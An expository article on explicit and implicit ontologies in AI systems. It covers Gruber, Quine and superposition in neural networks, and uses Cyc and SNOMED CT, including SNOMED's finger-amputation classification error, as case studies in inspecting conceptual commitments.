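# Explicit and implicit ontologies in AI systems, and whether their conceptual commitments can be inspected

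## What an ontology is and what it takes to inspect one

An ontology is an account of the kinds of things that exist in some domain and the relations between them. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Computer scientists use it more narrowly, for the categories and relations a program needs to deal with its subject. *Semantics, Ontology and Explanation* (Guizzardi and Guarino, 2023) gives the Amsterdam subway map as an everyday example. To understand the map, a reader has to accept that there are lines, which have directions, consist of stations and cross one another. The map leaves out other features of the subway, such as the depth of a tunnel or the age of a train.

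Some AI systems have an explicit ontology, which people wrote down as symbols with stated definitions. A trained neural network has no such written definitions, but it still treats some inputs alike and others differently. The way it divides up its domain is its implicit ontology. People who depend on a system have a practical reason to find out which distinctions it draws. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, a program for drug synthesis might have no concept of a drug interaction, so it could never warn of one even if its chemistry were good.

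### Gruber's definition and the ladder of formality

The best-known definition of an ontology in computer science is from *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993), which defines it as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is a simplified view of some area, made up of the objects, concepts and relations that someone presumes to exist there. A specification expresses that view as a vocabulary with definitions. Gruber's system, Ontolingua, paired each term with a comment in English and with axioms, which are formal statements that constrain how programs may use the term. Its sample definition of a connection between the parts of a device includes an axiom that if one thing connects to another, both are components and neither is a part of the other.

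Gruber held that every knowledge-based system has a conceptualization behind it, whether or not anyone has spelled it out. He counted a program as committed to a written ontology if its observable actions are logically consistent with that ontology, regardless of its internal workings. This test suited his purpose of letting programs with different internals exchange knowledge. It is a weak test of what goes on inside a program, because a program that never answers a question about connections is consistent with any axiom about them. Gruber acknowledged that commitment in his sense guarantees consistency but not completeness.

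Specifications vary widely in how precise they are. The table shows the usual levels, from informal to formal, using cats as the example throughout.

| Form | What it might record | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | An English sentence defining "cat" | Spelling and grammar, but not whether two definitions conflict |
| Taxonomy | "Cat" sits under "mammal", and "mammal" under "animal" | Whether the tree has a loop that puts a category above itself |
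| Graph | Labeled arrows, such as "cat, has part, tail" | Little, until someone adds rules for what the labels mean |
| Description logic | Every cat is a mammal, and nothing is both a mammal and a fish | Whether the statements contradict each other, with an answer certain to arrive |
| First-order logic | Any statement built from "every", "some", "and", "not" and relations among several things | Contradictions, though the search may never end if there are none |

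A taxonomy is organized by subsumption, in which everything of one kind is also of a more general kind. Toyoshima and Niki, in *Subsumption in the Mirror of Ontological and Logical Choices*, set out the standard version from description logic. "Mammal" subsumes "cat" if, under every interpretation of the terms that the ontology allows, the set of cats lies inside the set of mammals. Description logic is a restricted part of first-order logic, and its designers chose the restrictions so that a program can always settle such questions in finite time. SNOMED CT, a large medical vocabulary, uses description logic in this way. The restrictions also limit what can be expressed. For example, the first-order version of one of Gruber's sample sentences, "All writers are misunderstood by some reader", requires a reader who reads a document and fails to understand that same document. A basic description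 logic cannot express that the document read and the document not understood are the same.

The choice of logic also brings commitments. Under the standard definition, one category subsumes another if it contains all of the other's members. An impossible category such as "cat that is not a cat" has no members, so every category subsumes it, including "teapot". People who pick an ontology language take on this consequence, though few consider it. Toyoshima and Niki examine a non-classical logic that blocks inferences of this kind.

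The less formal an ontology is, the more of its meaning readers must supply themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares writing an informal ontology to tapping out the rhythm of a song. Listeners struggle to name the tune, and the tapper, who hears the melody in their head, struggles to see why.

### What a theory says there is

An ontology can contain many statements without being committed to the existence of many things. The usual test for such commitments comes from W. V. Quine's essay *On What There Is* (1948), which proposed that a theory is committed to those entities, and only those, that its variables must be able to refer to for the theory to be true. A variable in logic works like the word "something". "Some dogs are white" requires at least one white dog among the things that "something" ranges over, but it does not require a further entity called doghood or whiteness.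 "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" does require species, which are abstract, unless someone finds a way to rephrase the sentence without them. Using a name does not commit a theory to the thing named. "Pegasus does not exist" can be true without there being a Pegasus, because it can be rephrased as "nothing is the winged horse that Bellerophon captured".

Two formulas about unicorns in the encyclopedia's entry on information systems show the difference that this makes in a written ontology. The formula

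∃x unicorn(x)

reads "there is an x such that x is a unicorn". It is a strong commitment, and an unwise one, because it is false unless a unicorn exists. Now take

∀x (unicorn(x) ⇒ ∃y (horn(y) ∧ part(y, x)))

which reads "anything that is a unicorn has a horn as a part". This is true in a world without unicorns, and even in a world without horns. It is a weak commitment about what a unicorn would be like. It stays harmless until someone adds that a unicorn exists, at which point a horn must exist too.

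An ontology with weak commitments is safe, but one with hardly any commitments is of little use. The same entry distinguishes errors of commission, such as requiring the Earth to be flat, from errors of omission, such as leaving out time or action.

Quine's test has limits that matter for AI. It shows what exists according to a theory, which Quine explicitly separated from what actually exists. It also applies, strictly, only to sentences in first-order logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* points out that anything in ordinary language must first be paraphrased, and that people who dispute the paraphrase will also dispute the commitments. False theories cause a further problem. Suppose a theory counts as committed to unicorns if every collection of actual things that would make it true contains a unicorn. No collection of actual things makes "there is a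 unicorn" true, so by default that sentence counts as committed to unicorns, centaurs and everything else. Anyone inspecting an AI system may face the same problem, since the system may rely on a category that nothing in the world fits.

The entry also distinguishes a theory's ontology in Quine's sense, the things it requires to exist, from its "ideology", the concepts it can express. The horn formula does not require unicorns to exist, but its vocabulary includes "unicorn", "horn" and "part". For AI systems, the concepts are often more interesting. A network that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs relies on the distinction between cats and dogs, even though its outputs are not claims about what exists. A useful notion of ontological commitment for AI systems must therefore cover what a system must distinguish as well as what must exist for it to be right.

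### Commitments that nobody writes down

Quine looked for ontological commitments in a theory's sentences, but Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, found them already present in the choice of a format. They argued that a representation stands in for something in the world so that a program can reason about it without acting on it. No stand-in is perfect, so each one captures some features and leaves out the rest. Choosing a representation therefore means making a set of ontological commitments, which they compared to "a strong pair of glasses" that sharpens one part of the view and blurs another.

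Their examples come from engineering and medicine. An engineer can treat a circuit as separate components joined by connections along which signals travel instantly. If the electrodynamics matter, the engineer instead treats a resistor in that circuit as an extended medium through which a wave moves at finite speed. Two early programs for medical diagnosis also represented medicine differently. MYCIN used rules to represent it as empirical associations between symptoms and diseases. INTERNIST used frames, which are descriptions of typical cases, to represent it as a set of prototypical diseases, and matched each patient against them.

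In INTERNIST the commitments built up in layers. The decision to use frames meant thinking in prototypes, defaults and a hierarchy. Its designers then decided that the prototypes would be diseases and that the hierarchy would follow organ systems, with headings such as liver disease and kidney disease. Finally, they had to choose the entries, which raised the question of what counts as a disease. Davis and colleagues mention alcoholism and chronic fatigue syndrome as cases that doctors have disagreed about.

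They concede in a footnote that "ontological commitment" may not be quite the right phrase, because they mean ways of viewing the world rather than claims about what it contains. Even so, someone could read every rule in MYCIN and find no line stating that medicine consists of rules. A hand-written system can therefore have an explicit ontology and still rest on commitments that aren't written anywhere in it.

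### When information counts as explicit

In "When is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh questioned whether a visible symbol is enough to make information explicit. According to Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, Kirsh began with what makes written words seem explicit. A word has a definite place on the page, it has a determinate meaning that it keeps when it moves to another sentence, and a person who knows the language understands it without translating. Kirsh gave priority to the ease of getting at the meaning. On his account, explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed", measured by how much computation a given user needs to extract it.

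The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number. Both are in plain view, but most readers have to do some work to get 5 from the phrase, so it encodes the number less explicitly. For someone who knows the powers of five by heart, there is almost no difference. Explicitness in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. An ontology file with a hundred thousand axioms may be open to everyone, but a consequence that takes forty of them to derive is not explicit to a person scrolling through the file. It may be close to explicit for a program built to derive such consequences.

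Steiner objects that this measures whether information is accessible rather than whether it is present. Unused knowledge would count as explicit merely because the system could easily call on it, while information used inside one isolated component would not count because other components cannot reach it. He proposes instead that a system represents something explicitly when it currently contains a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content and no other. The structure may share parts with other structures but cannot be identical to any of them.

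Anyone inspecting a system needs both ideas. Steiner's condition concerns whether there is a separate thing to find, and Kirsh's concerns how much work it takes to read it. Inspectors have to apply Kirsh's measure to themselves as well as to the system, because a person may need months of research to extract information that a network can extract in one step of arithmetic.

### How a neural network holds concepts

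A neural network is a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one value affects the next. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the activation, the list of numbers a layer computes, changes with each input. Steiner treats the weights as the clearest case of information that is not explicit, since the same weights serve many pieces of knowledge at once, yet they affect everything the network does.

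There is more to inspect in activations, which are lists of numbers. A list of four thousand numbers marks a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, just as a list of two marks a point on a sheet of paper. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that an activation reaches further along the direction when more of the concept is present in the input. This assumption is empirical and may hold for some concepts but not others. Researchers score an activation a against a direction d of length one by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results: a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

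If every concept had a direction at right angles to all the rest, a layer with two numbers could hold two concepts. Networks can fit in more by letting directions overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose that a two-number layer has to register whether a text is about chess, cooking or tax law, and that the three directions point 120 degrees apart:

- chess: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tax law: (−0.5, −0.87)

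A text about chess alone gives the activation (1, 0). It scores 1 for chess and −0.5 for each of the other two topics, so if the next layer treats negative scores as zero, it recovers the topic exactly. A text about chess and cooking gives the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and both topics score only 0.5 because each partly cancels the other. A text about all three gives (0, 0), from which the topics can't be recovered. The arrangement therefore works well when the concepts rarely appear together. Real layers have far more room, since a space of several thousand dimensions holds many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

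Superposition makes inspection harder because a single number can contribute to several concepts. The first number in the example contributes to all three, so it has no meaning of its own, and examining a layer number by number will not produce a list of concepts. Researchers have to find the directions by another method, such as a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

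### Four tests for a reading

Quine's criterion applies to sentences, so to use it on an activation, someone must first supply a sentence, such as "this direction stands for chess", and then show that it is right. Written ontologies also need interpretation, as MYCIN's unwritten commitments suggest. Four tests help in judging any such interpretation, which can pass one test and fail another.

A commitment is readable if a person can state it correctly from what is shown. Guizzardi and Guarino discuss a common kind of software design diagram, in which a line joins healthcare providers to the people they treat. Every symbol is legible, but the diagram does not show whether a person's several providers take part in one treatment or in different ones, or whether they treat the person at the same time or in turn. A reader who has only the diagram cannot say what "treated" means, so the diagram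 fails on readability.

Coverage is the share of what the system uses that the reading captures. A printout of the disease names in INTERNIST would be accurate and easy to follow but would leave out the symptoms the program matched and the hierarchy of organ systems. For a network, researchers can estimate coverage by keeping only the part of an activation they have named and measuring how much of the network's performance remains. If a classifier that normally identifies 90 birds out of 100 drops to 60, the named concepts leave out something it relies on.

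A reading has a causal role if changing what was read changes behavior in the way the reading predicts. In Ontolingua, for example, an English comment on connections states that connected components cannot be subparts of each other, and an axiom states the same rule formally. Ontolingua never parsed the comments, so rewriting this one to state the opposite would change no inference, but deleting the clause about subparts from the axiom would let a program accept a connection between an engine and one of its own pistons. Networks need the same kind of check because a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations, can succeed on information that the network computes but never uses. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by intervening, which means altering the internal value and observing the output.

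A method is stable if it gives the same reading when someone repeats it with a different random starting point, other data or other wording. For example, a program might sort a newspaper's archive into ten topics by starting from a random grouping and improving it step by step. One run might end with a single topic for sport, while a second run on the same articles separates football from other sports and merges business with politics to keep the total at ten. Both groupings could be valid, but neither can be treated as the only list of topics in the archive.

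## Cyc: common sense written down by hand

Cyc is an attempt to write down the common sense that adults share, in a form a program can reason with. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and from 1995 he ran it through his own company, Cycorp. His teams wrote tens of millions of statements by hand, in symbols with English names. Few systems contain so much that a person can read, so Cyc is a good case for asking how much an inspector can learn about a system's conceptual commitments by reading it.

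Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) presented Cyc as a cure for brittle software. Expert systems of the time, such as MYCIN, applied a specialist's rules and had no other knowledge to use when a case went beyond them. People in that position use general knowledge, for example that an object can't be in two places at once. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because their writers assume that every reader knows them. The team therefore planned to encode about 400 varied articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the knowledge a reader needed to understand them. A larger staff would then copy and edit those entries to cover the other 30,000 or so articles.

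The Cyc team began with the article on coke, the fuel. It mentions that coke comes from heating coal and that blast furnaces use it to extract metal, but it doesn't explain why anyone does this. The team had to add that people run industrial processes when the products are worth more than the inputs. A harder example came from the AI researcher John McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader concludes at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To reproduce this inference, the team had to record that people react only to events they are conscious of, and that news of famous people spreads, especially to their allies and enemies. They then asked why people pass news on, and entered a rough tree of human goals.

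### How Cyc stores a statement

Cyc's language, CycL, builds statements from constants, which name individual things such as France, collections such as trees, and relations. Constants that name relations are called predicates. The predicate physicallyLocatedIn, for example, relates a thing to the place that contains it. Functions make new terms from existing ones, so LiquidForm(nitrogen) can refer to liquid nitrogen without a separate constant. Rules use variables to cover many cases. The team at first used frames, the format used for diseases in INTERNIST. Lenat (1995) recounted in *CYC* that frames were awkward for sentences such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize". By the late 1980s CycL had become an extended form of first-order logic that could express beliefs, wishes and statements about other statements.

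A writer using formal notation has to choose between meanings that English leaves open. One encyclopedia article reported that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. Lenat and colleagues found six things this could mean, including that the wings are short in absolute length, shorter than those of most water birds, or short relative to the grebe's body when compared with the same ratio in other water birds. The last of these was the intended meaning. Cyc had a separate relation for each, so the formal version is more precise on this point than the original sentence.

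Almost every statement in Cyc holds only by default. One is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which fails in the dark and during heart surgery. Lenat's team at first put all statements into one pool and tried to make each true regardless of circumstances. They later sorted them into contexts, also called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. The statement about noses belongs to a context that assumes adequate light, so it doesn't conflict with the statement that you cannot see anything, which belongs to a context of total darkness. Cyc can likewise name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and answer in its real-world context that there are none. Anyone applying Quine's test for what a theory requires to exist therefore has to apply it to one microtheory at a time.

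Defaults can still conflict within a context. Cyc then collects arguments for and against each answer and ranks them with further rules. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc prefers the argument about Vitoria because it is more specific, and answers that Fred speaks Basque.

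### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus also work through an everyday inference. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether the person is smiling. The formal description of the scene introduces a person p, a daughter d and an event e. It records that p sees e, that e is an event of walking, that d performs it, and that no earlier event of d walking exists. Six rules connect the scene to the question:

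- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who is performing it and what the action is.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

In logic the rule about love reads

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

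which means that every person loves anyone they are a parent of.

The program starts by assuming that p is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction. It combines the rules about daughters and love to get "people love their daughters", and applies this to the scene to get "p loves d". From the rule about seeing, it infers that p knows d is walking. Since d has never walked before, this is her first step and therefore a significant accomplishment. Someone p loves has accomplished something, so p is happy and smiles. This contradicts the starting assumption, so the program returns yes. Users can ask why and see the chain of steps, and Cyc can turn each step into stilted but readable English.

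The English version is easy to follow, so a reader can miss a gap in it. By seeing the event, p learns who is walking, but none of the six rules implies that p knows d has never walked before. p needs that knowledge to find out about an accomplishment. A program that worked strictly from these rules would need another rule, such as that parents usually know whether their child can walk.

The result is also an argument rather than a proof, because the rules are only usually true. If six rules each held 95 percent of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain would hold about 74 percent of the time. A chain of a hundred steps at 99 percent each would hold only about 37 percent of the time, and Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments of that length. They acknowledge that errors are more likely in long chains. Cyc doesn't calculate how this risk accumulates, because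 Lenat abandoned numerical certainties for most rules. He did so because builders of expert systems had begun adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another, which becomes unmanageable when dozens of people write hundreds of thousands of rules.

A general theorem prover could in principle work on any CycL statement, but very slowly, so Cycorp wrote more than 1,100 specialized reasoners, each with a quick method for one type of problem. For example, to answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, one reasoner uses a precomputed table of locations instead of following dozens of links from city to galaxy. Lenat's team kept the general prover as a last resort until they noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They switched it off around 2013. In practice, Cyc can therefore reach only some of the conclusions that follow from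 its axioms, and which ones it can reach depends on the reasoners its programmers have written.

### What it cost and what became of it

Lenat expected hand-coding to be a temporary phase. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, argued that programs learn at the edge of what they already know, so a program with very little knowledge learns very slowly. Once Cyc held enough, it would learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He gave a tongue-in-cheek date for this, September 1, 1994. His successive reports show how the work grew:

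| Year | What Cyc held | Work done | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | First trial articles | One year by a small team | About 150 person-years of data entry for a desk encyclopedia |
| 1989 | Half a million entries | Not stated | Some 50 million entries by the end of 1994, then learning from texts |
| 1995 | About a million axioms using 100,000 concepts | 100 person-years | Rapid progress in machine learning over the next ten years |
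| 2023 | Tens of millions of assertions | 2,000 person-years | Partnership with language models |

Counts of entries, axioms and assertions may not be comparable, and Lenat called the exact count "a red herring". Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995, and a single rule that two occupations rarely overlap, unless one is a type of the other, replaced about a million separate statements such as "doctors are rarely plumbers". A better measure is whether Cyc took over the work of expanding its own knowledge, and it did not. In 2023 people were still checking each axiom by hand before it was added.

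Cyc found commercial users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) described a system for the Cleveland Clinic that would search for patients to enroll in clinical studies and explain why it chose them. Cycorp released a reduced public version, OpenCyc, in 2002 and withdrew it in 2017. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls the reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system was closed. Lenat died in 2023. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, put the total cost at $200 million for about 30 million assertions and judged that the project had failed, because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Liu's verdict concerns general intelligence, but a program can fall short of that and still have commitments that people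 can inspect, which was Cyc's main selling point by the end.

### The case for pairing Cyc with a language model

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Marcus, a critic of relying on neural networks alone, listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, starting with explanation. A user who keeps asking "why?" should reach ever more basic knowledge and eventually some stated starting points, each with a known source. Cyc's trace records every rule in an argument and where it came from. For contrast, they describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for a reference and received a nonexistent article credited to real researchers in a real journal. Language models have improved a great deal since early 2023, so mistakes from that time are weak evidence about current models. Their argument about sources holds up better, because even a correct answer from a language model does not come with a record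 of the premises that produced it.

They proposed five ways to combine the two kinds of system. Cyc could check a language model's statements, supply explanations for its answers, and add inferences the model would not have drawn during a conversation. It could also generate training data made up of millions of obvious truths, such as that cats can breathe, which rarely appear in text because people seldom write them down. A language model could also draft new statements in CycL for Cyc to correct.

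The Cyc team tested this kind of drafting by asking GPT-3, an early language model, to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result amazed them at first. On closer reading, they found that the date was touching the object, several predicates had wrong names or arguments, and "you" had disappeared. They still thought it might take less work to start from such a draft than from English alone. The episode also shows how easily a formula containing familiar English words can pass for correct, even among people who work with CycL every day.

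Lenat and Marcus's best evidence for explanation comes from a project with the Cleveland Clinic on genetic mutations and disease. Many of the correlations found statistically were spurious, so Cyc searched for a causal chain behind each correlation. In one case, about ten steps led from a mutation, through a protein and a reaction, to early osteoporosis. The chain also implied slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patient database. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many such chains passed this check, but a chain that makes a new prediction gives an inspector more to check than a correlation alone.

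### What the symbols leave out

Much of what a person takes from a formula comes from its English names. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a program does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his remark that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, describes a test McDermott proposed. In a program that records happiness as a state of mind, replacing the symbol STATE-OF-MIND with a meaningless one leaves IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which looks far less impressive.

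McDermott wrote this before Cyc existed, but his test applies to the inference about the smile. If someone replaced "loves", "parent" and "Smiling" with random codes throughout, the program would draw the same inference, but a human reader could not tell what it was about.

Lenat's papers contain a partial reply. Lenat and colleagues held that Cyc's entries were "nothing more than their set of interconnections". Lenat added that the team avoided "impenetrable" predicates, so Cyc could not have a predicate LaysEggsInWater without also having eggs and water. If one symbol lost its name, a reader could often identify it from the others. For example, a part that an animal has exactly one of, at the top of the neck and about a tenth of the body's size, is probably a head. The six rules about the smile are too few to identify "loves" this way, because all six remain plausible if it is replaced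 with "is proud of". Further rules could distinguish the two, such as a rule that people often go on loving a relative they are ashamed of, but a reader can't tell from the name "loves" whether anyone has written them.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, raised a broader objection in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991), a reply to a paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum. Smith argued that the meaning of a representation depends on its use and its circumstances, so a store of explicit statements cannot contain all of it. Microtheories answer part of this objection. Lenat allowed for contexts as brief as one point in a conversation, where "now" and "he" have definite meanings. But a context is itself described in symbols, and the description is never complete. Lenat and Marcus grant that two statements about a car accident share details down to the position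 of each blade of grass, and that most of these details will never be stated.

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, found a different omission when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's 1983 article, explains that the rule exists because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained neither fact. When a user asked "why?", the program could show which rule needed the information and what goal that rule served, but it could not justify the rule itself.

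Other knowledge was present only in the arrangement of the rules. Some rules checked that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, on the unstated assumption that children are not alcoholics. The order in which programmers entered the rules often determined which disease MYCIN considered first. Although the program diagnosed infections with E. coli, Clancey found no explicit statement in it that E. coli is a bacterium. Each rule was readable, but a student who read them all would not have learned why they were right or why the program applied them in that order.

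Cyc's method partly filled such gaps, because its builders asked what a reader must know to make sense of each fact. Lenat and colleagues saw that this could lead to an endless series of further facts, but in their experience it ended quickly, in basic facts about human motives, economics and everyday physics. Clancey thought that a causal explanation has no natural last level. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads to bones, then to chemical bonding, and the right place to stop depends on the purpose and knowledge of the person asking. Both could be right about their own material. Most readers of a story about Wellington will accept that people want to be noticed without further explanation, but a pharmacologist may want to know why tetracycline blackens the teeth.

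In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled labeling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He came to think that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." He also concluded that a system's status as a "glass box" depends on whether the people looking in share the practices that give the symbols their point.

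### Inspecting millions of axioms

Any single axiom in Cyc is fairly readable to someone who knows CycL, subject to the limits that McDermott and Clancey identified. But a person who read one assertion every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years to read all 30 million. According to Lenat and Marcus, a single step of reasoning from those assertions could generate tens of billions of new conclusions. By Kirsh's measure, which counts the work a user must do to extract information, nearly all of these conclusions are far from explicit for a human reader.

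In practice, people inspect Cyc by asking it a question and reading the trace. This works well for an answer that Cyc gives, but the trace reveals little about the answers to other questions. When Cyc gives no answer, the user can't tell whether it lacks a fact, lacks the right reasoner, or ran out of time. Its behavior therefore depends on its specialized reasoners, rules for ranking arguments, and time limits as well as its axioms, and Cycorp kept the code of the inference engine private.

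Cyc does much better on causal role, because its reasoners work from its axioms. In the example of Fred, an inspector can predict that deleting the statement about Vitoria should change the answer from Basque to Spanish. Such predictions are less certain when Cyc has several arguments for the same conclusion, as it often does, because the answer may not change if one of them is removed.

There is less evidence on stability. Lenat recognized that one person might use a colleague's term in a slightly different sense, or enter the same knowledge again under another name. He reported that the knowledge base appeared to be converging, since each new fact took less and less work to enter. This evidence is indirect, because work also gets easier when people copy existing entries without noticing that they understand them differently. Two teams could test convergence directly by encoding the same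 articles separately and comparing the results. Even a single team's terms may change in meaning. Clancey had observed in MYCIN that a concept tends to become more general as people add to a knowledge base, and he came to believe that choosing a representation carefully could not prevent this.

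## SNOMED CT: a medical ontology that software can check

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for health records in which each concept has a code, one or more names and a place in a hierarchy. It lets clinicians record the same condition in the same way, so software at another hospital can find and interpret the entry. SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?* reports that it contains more than 360,000 concepts and that more than eighty countries use it. Te Whatu Ora, New Zealand's public health agency, counts about 1.2 million terms, since many concepts have synonyms.

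SNOMED International, a nonprofit in London with 54 member countries and territories, has maintained the vocabulary since 2007 and now publishes a new version every month. The changes listed in SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) include about 400 concepts for regions of chromosomes. Editors also retired eleven concepts for patients awaiting a procedure because they were administrative rather than medical. Countries can add their own concepts. The US National Library of Medicine's *SNOMED CT United States Edition* (2026) has 286 new ones and links over 142,000 concepts to American diagnosis codes.

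The hierarchy matters because researchers use it to find patients. A researcher studying diabetes can search for the diabetes concept and everything below it, so a misplaced concept puts the wrong patients in the study. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* notes that OHDSI, the largest network for observational health data, uses SNOMED CT as a standard vocabulary for diagnoses.

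Cyc's language can express beliefs, wishes and exceptions, but Cyc derives only some of the conclusions that follow from its axioms. SNOMED CT uses a much weaker logic, and software can work out its entire hierarchy.

### Definitions a program can use

The logic is a description logic called EL. It describes the world using concepts, which are kinds of things, such as inflammations, and roles, which are relations between things, such as "has location". The symbol ⊓ means "and". An existential restriction, written with ∃, covers everything that has a given relation to at least one thing of a given kind. Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues (2007), in *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators*, use appendicitis as an example:

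Appendicitis ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃has-location.Appendix

This reads "appendicitis is an inflammation that has an appendix as its location". The sign ≡ means that the two sides cover exactly the same things. Many concepts have only a partial definition, which uses the sign for subsumption:

LeftHand ⊑ BodyPart ⊓ LeftLateral

Every left hand is a body part on the left side, but so is every left foot. A program can therefore infer that a left hand is on the left side, but it can't infer that a body part on the left side is a left hand.

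A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from such statements. Suppose an editor defines a new concept as a suppurative inflammation located in the appendix. If the ontology already lists suppurative inflammation as a kind of inflammation, the reasoner places the new concept under appendicitis. Working out all such placements is called classification. Baader, Schulz and colleagues report in *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?* that positioning every concept by hand instead is prone to error, and that a reasoner called Snorocket can classify all of SNOMED CT in under a minute.

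Reasoning in EL is fast because the language has no "or" and no "not". In a logic with "or", a reasoner may have to consider each alternative separately, and twenty independent choices between two options give more than a million combinations. An EL reasoner never has to try alternatives. It applies a few simple rules, such as "if A is under B and B is under C, then A is under C", and adds each conclusion to a list. With n concepts and m roles, the list can hold at most n² conclusions of the form "A is under B" and m × n² of the form "every A has this relation to some B". The reasoner therefore finishes in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the ontology, and by then it has found every subsumption between named concepts that follows from the ontology.

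### How losing a finger became losing a hand

EL also can't express that the relation "part of" is transitive. Given that a finger is part of a hand and a hand is part of an upper limb, an EL reasoner doesn't conclude that a finger is part of an upper limb. SNOMED CT's designers worked around this with an encoding called SEP triplets, which splits each body part into three concepts. For the hand, these are:

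- HandE, the entire hand
- HandP, any proper part of a hand, such as a finger or a palm
- HandS, the "hand structure", which covers both the entire hand and its parts

To record that fingers are parts of hands, an editor writes that FingerS is a kind of HandP. Because "is a kind of" is transitive, the reasoner can follow a chain from FingerE through FingerS, HandP and HandS to UpperLimbP, whose members are all parts of an upper limb. The encoding also lets the reasoner correctly file finger injuries under hand injuries, if a finger injury is defined as an injury whose site is FingerS and a hand injury as one whose site is HandS.

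Amputations don't work this way, since a person who loses a finger still has a hand. In Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, a small model of the error needs only four statements:

1. AmputationOfFinger ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerS
2. AmputationOfHand ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandS
3. FingerS ⊑ HandP
4. HandP ⊑ HandS ⊓ ∃part.HandE

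By statement 3, every finger structure is a proper part of a hand, and by statement 4, every such part is a hand structure. Anything whose site is a finger structure therefore has a hand structure as its site. By statement 1, the amputation of a finger is an amputation at such a site, which is all that statement 2 requires for the amputation of a hand. The reasoner concludes

AmputationOfFinger ⊑ AmputationOfHand

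The January 2005 release of SNOMED CT contained this error, caused by the same misuse of the triplets. Its definitions were more complicated than those in the small model, and the conclusion depended on six axioms rather than four. Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues describe a related error, in which amputation of a finger was classified under amputation of the upper limb.

The reasoner's inference was correct. HandS covers the hand and all its parts, so statement 2 defines an amputation anywhere in the hand, which includes losing a finger. The mistake is in the name "amputation of hand", which clinicians understand as losing the whole hand. All four statements are easy to read, but an editor who took "hand structure" to mean "hand" would have found nothing wrong with them.

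### Two ways to repair it

The smaller repair is to define the amputations with the entire body parts, FingerE and HandE. An entire finger is a hand structure but not an entire hand, so the unwanted conclusion no longer follows. Injuries can still be defined with the S concepts. This works only if editors choose the right concept every time, and Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues found that they often did not. Many triplets in SNOMED CT were also incomplete, and it wasn't always clear whether a link meant "is a kind of" or "is part of".

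They therefore proposed replacing the triplets with a slightly stronger logic, EL+, which can express how roles combine. It remains polynomial. In EL+, an editor can write directly that a finger is a proper part of a hand and that this relation is transitive. Two location roles then separate injuries from amputations:

has-exact-location ⊑ has-location

has-location ∘ proper-part-of ⊑ has-location

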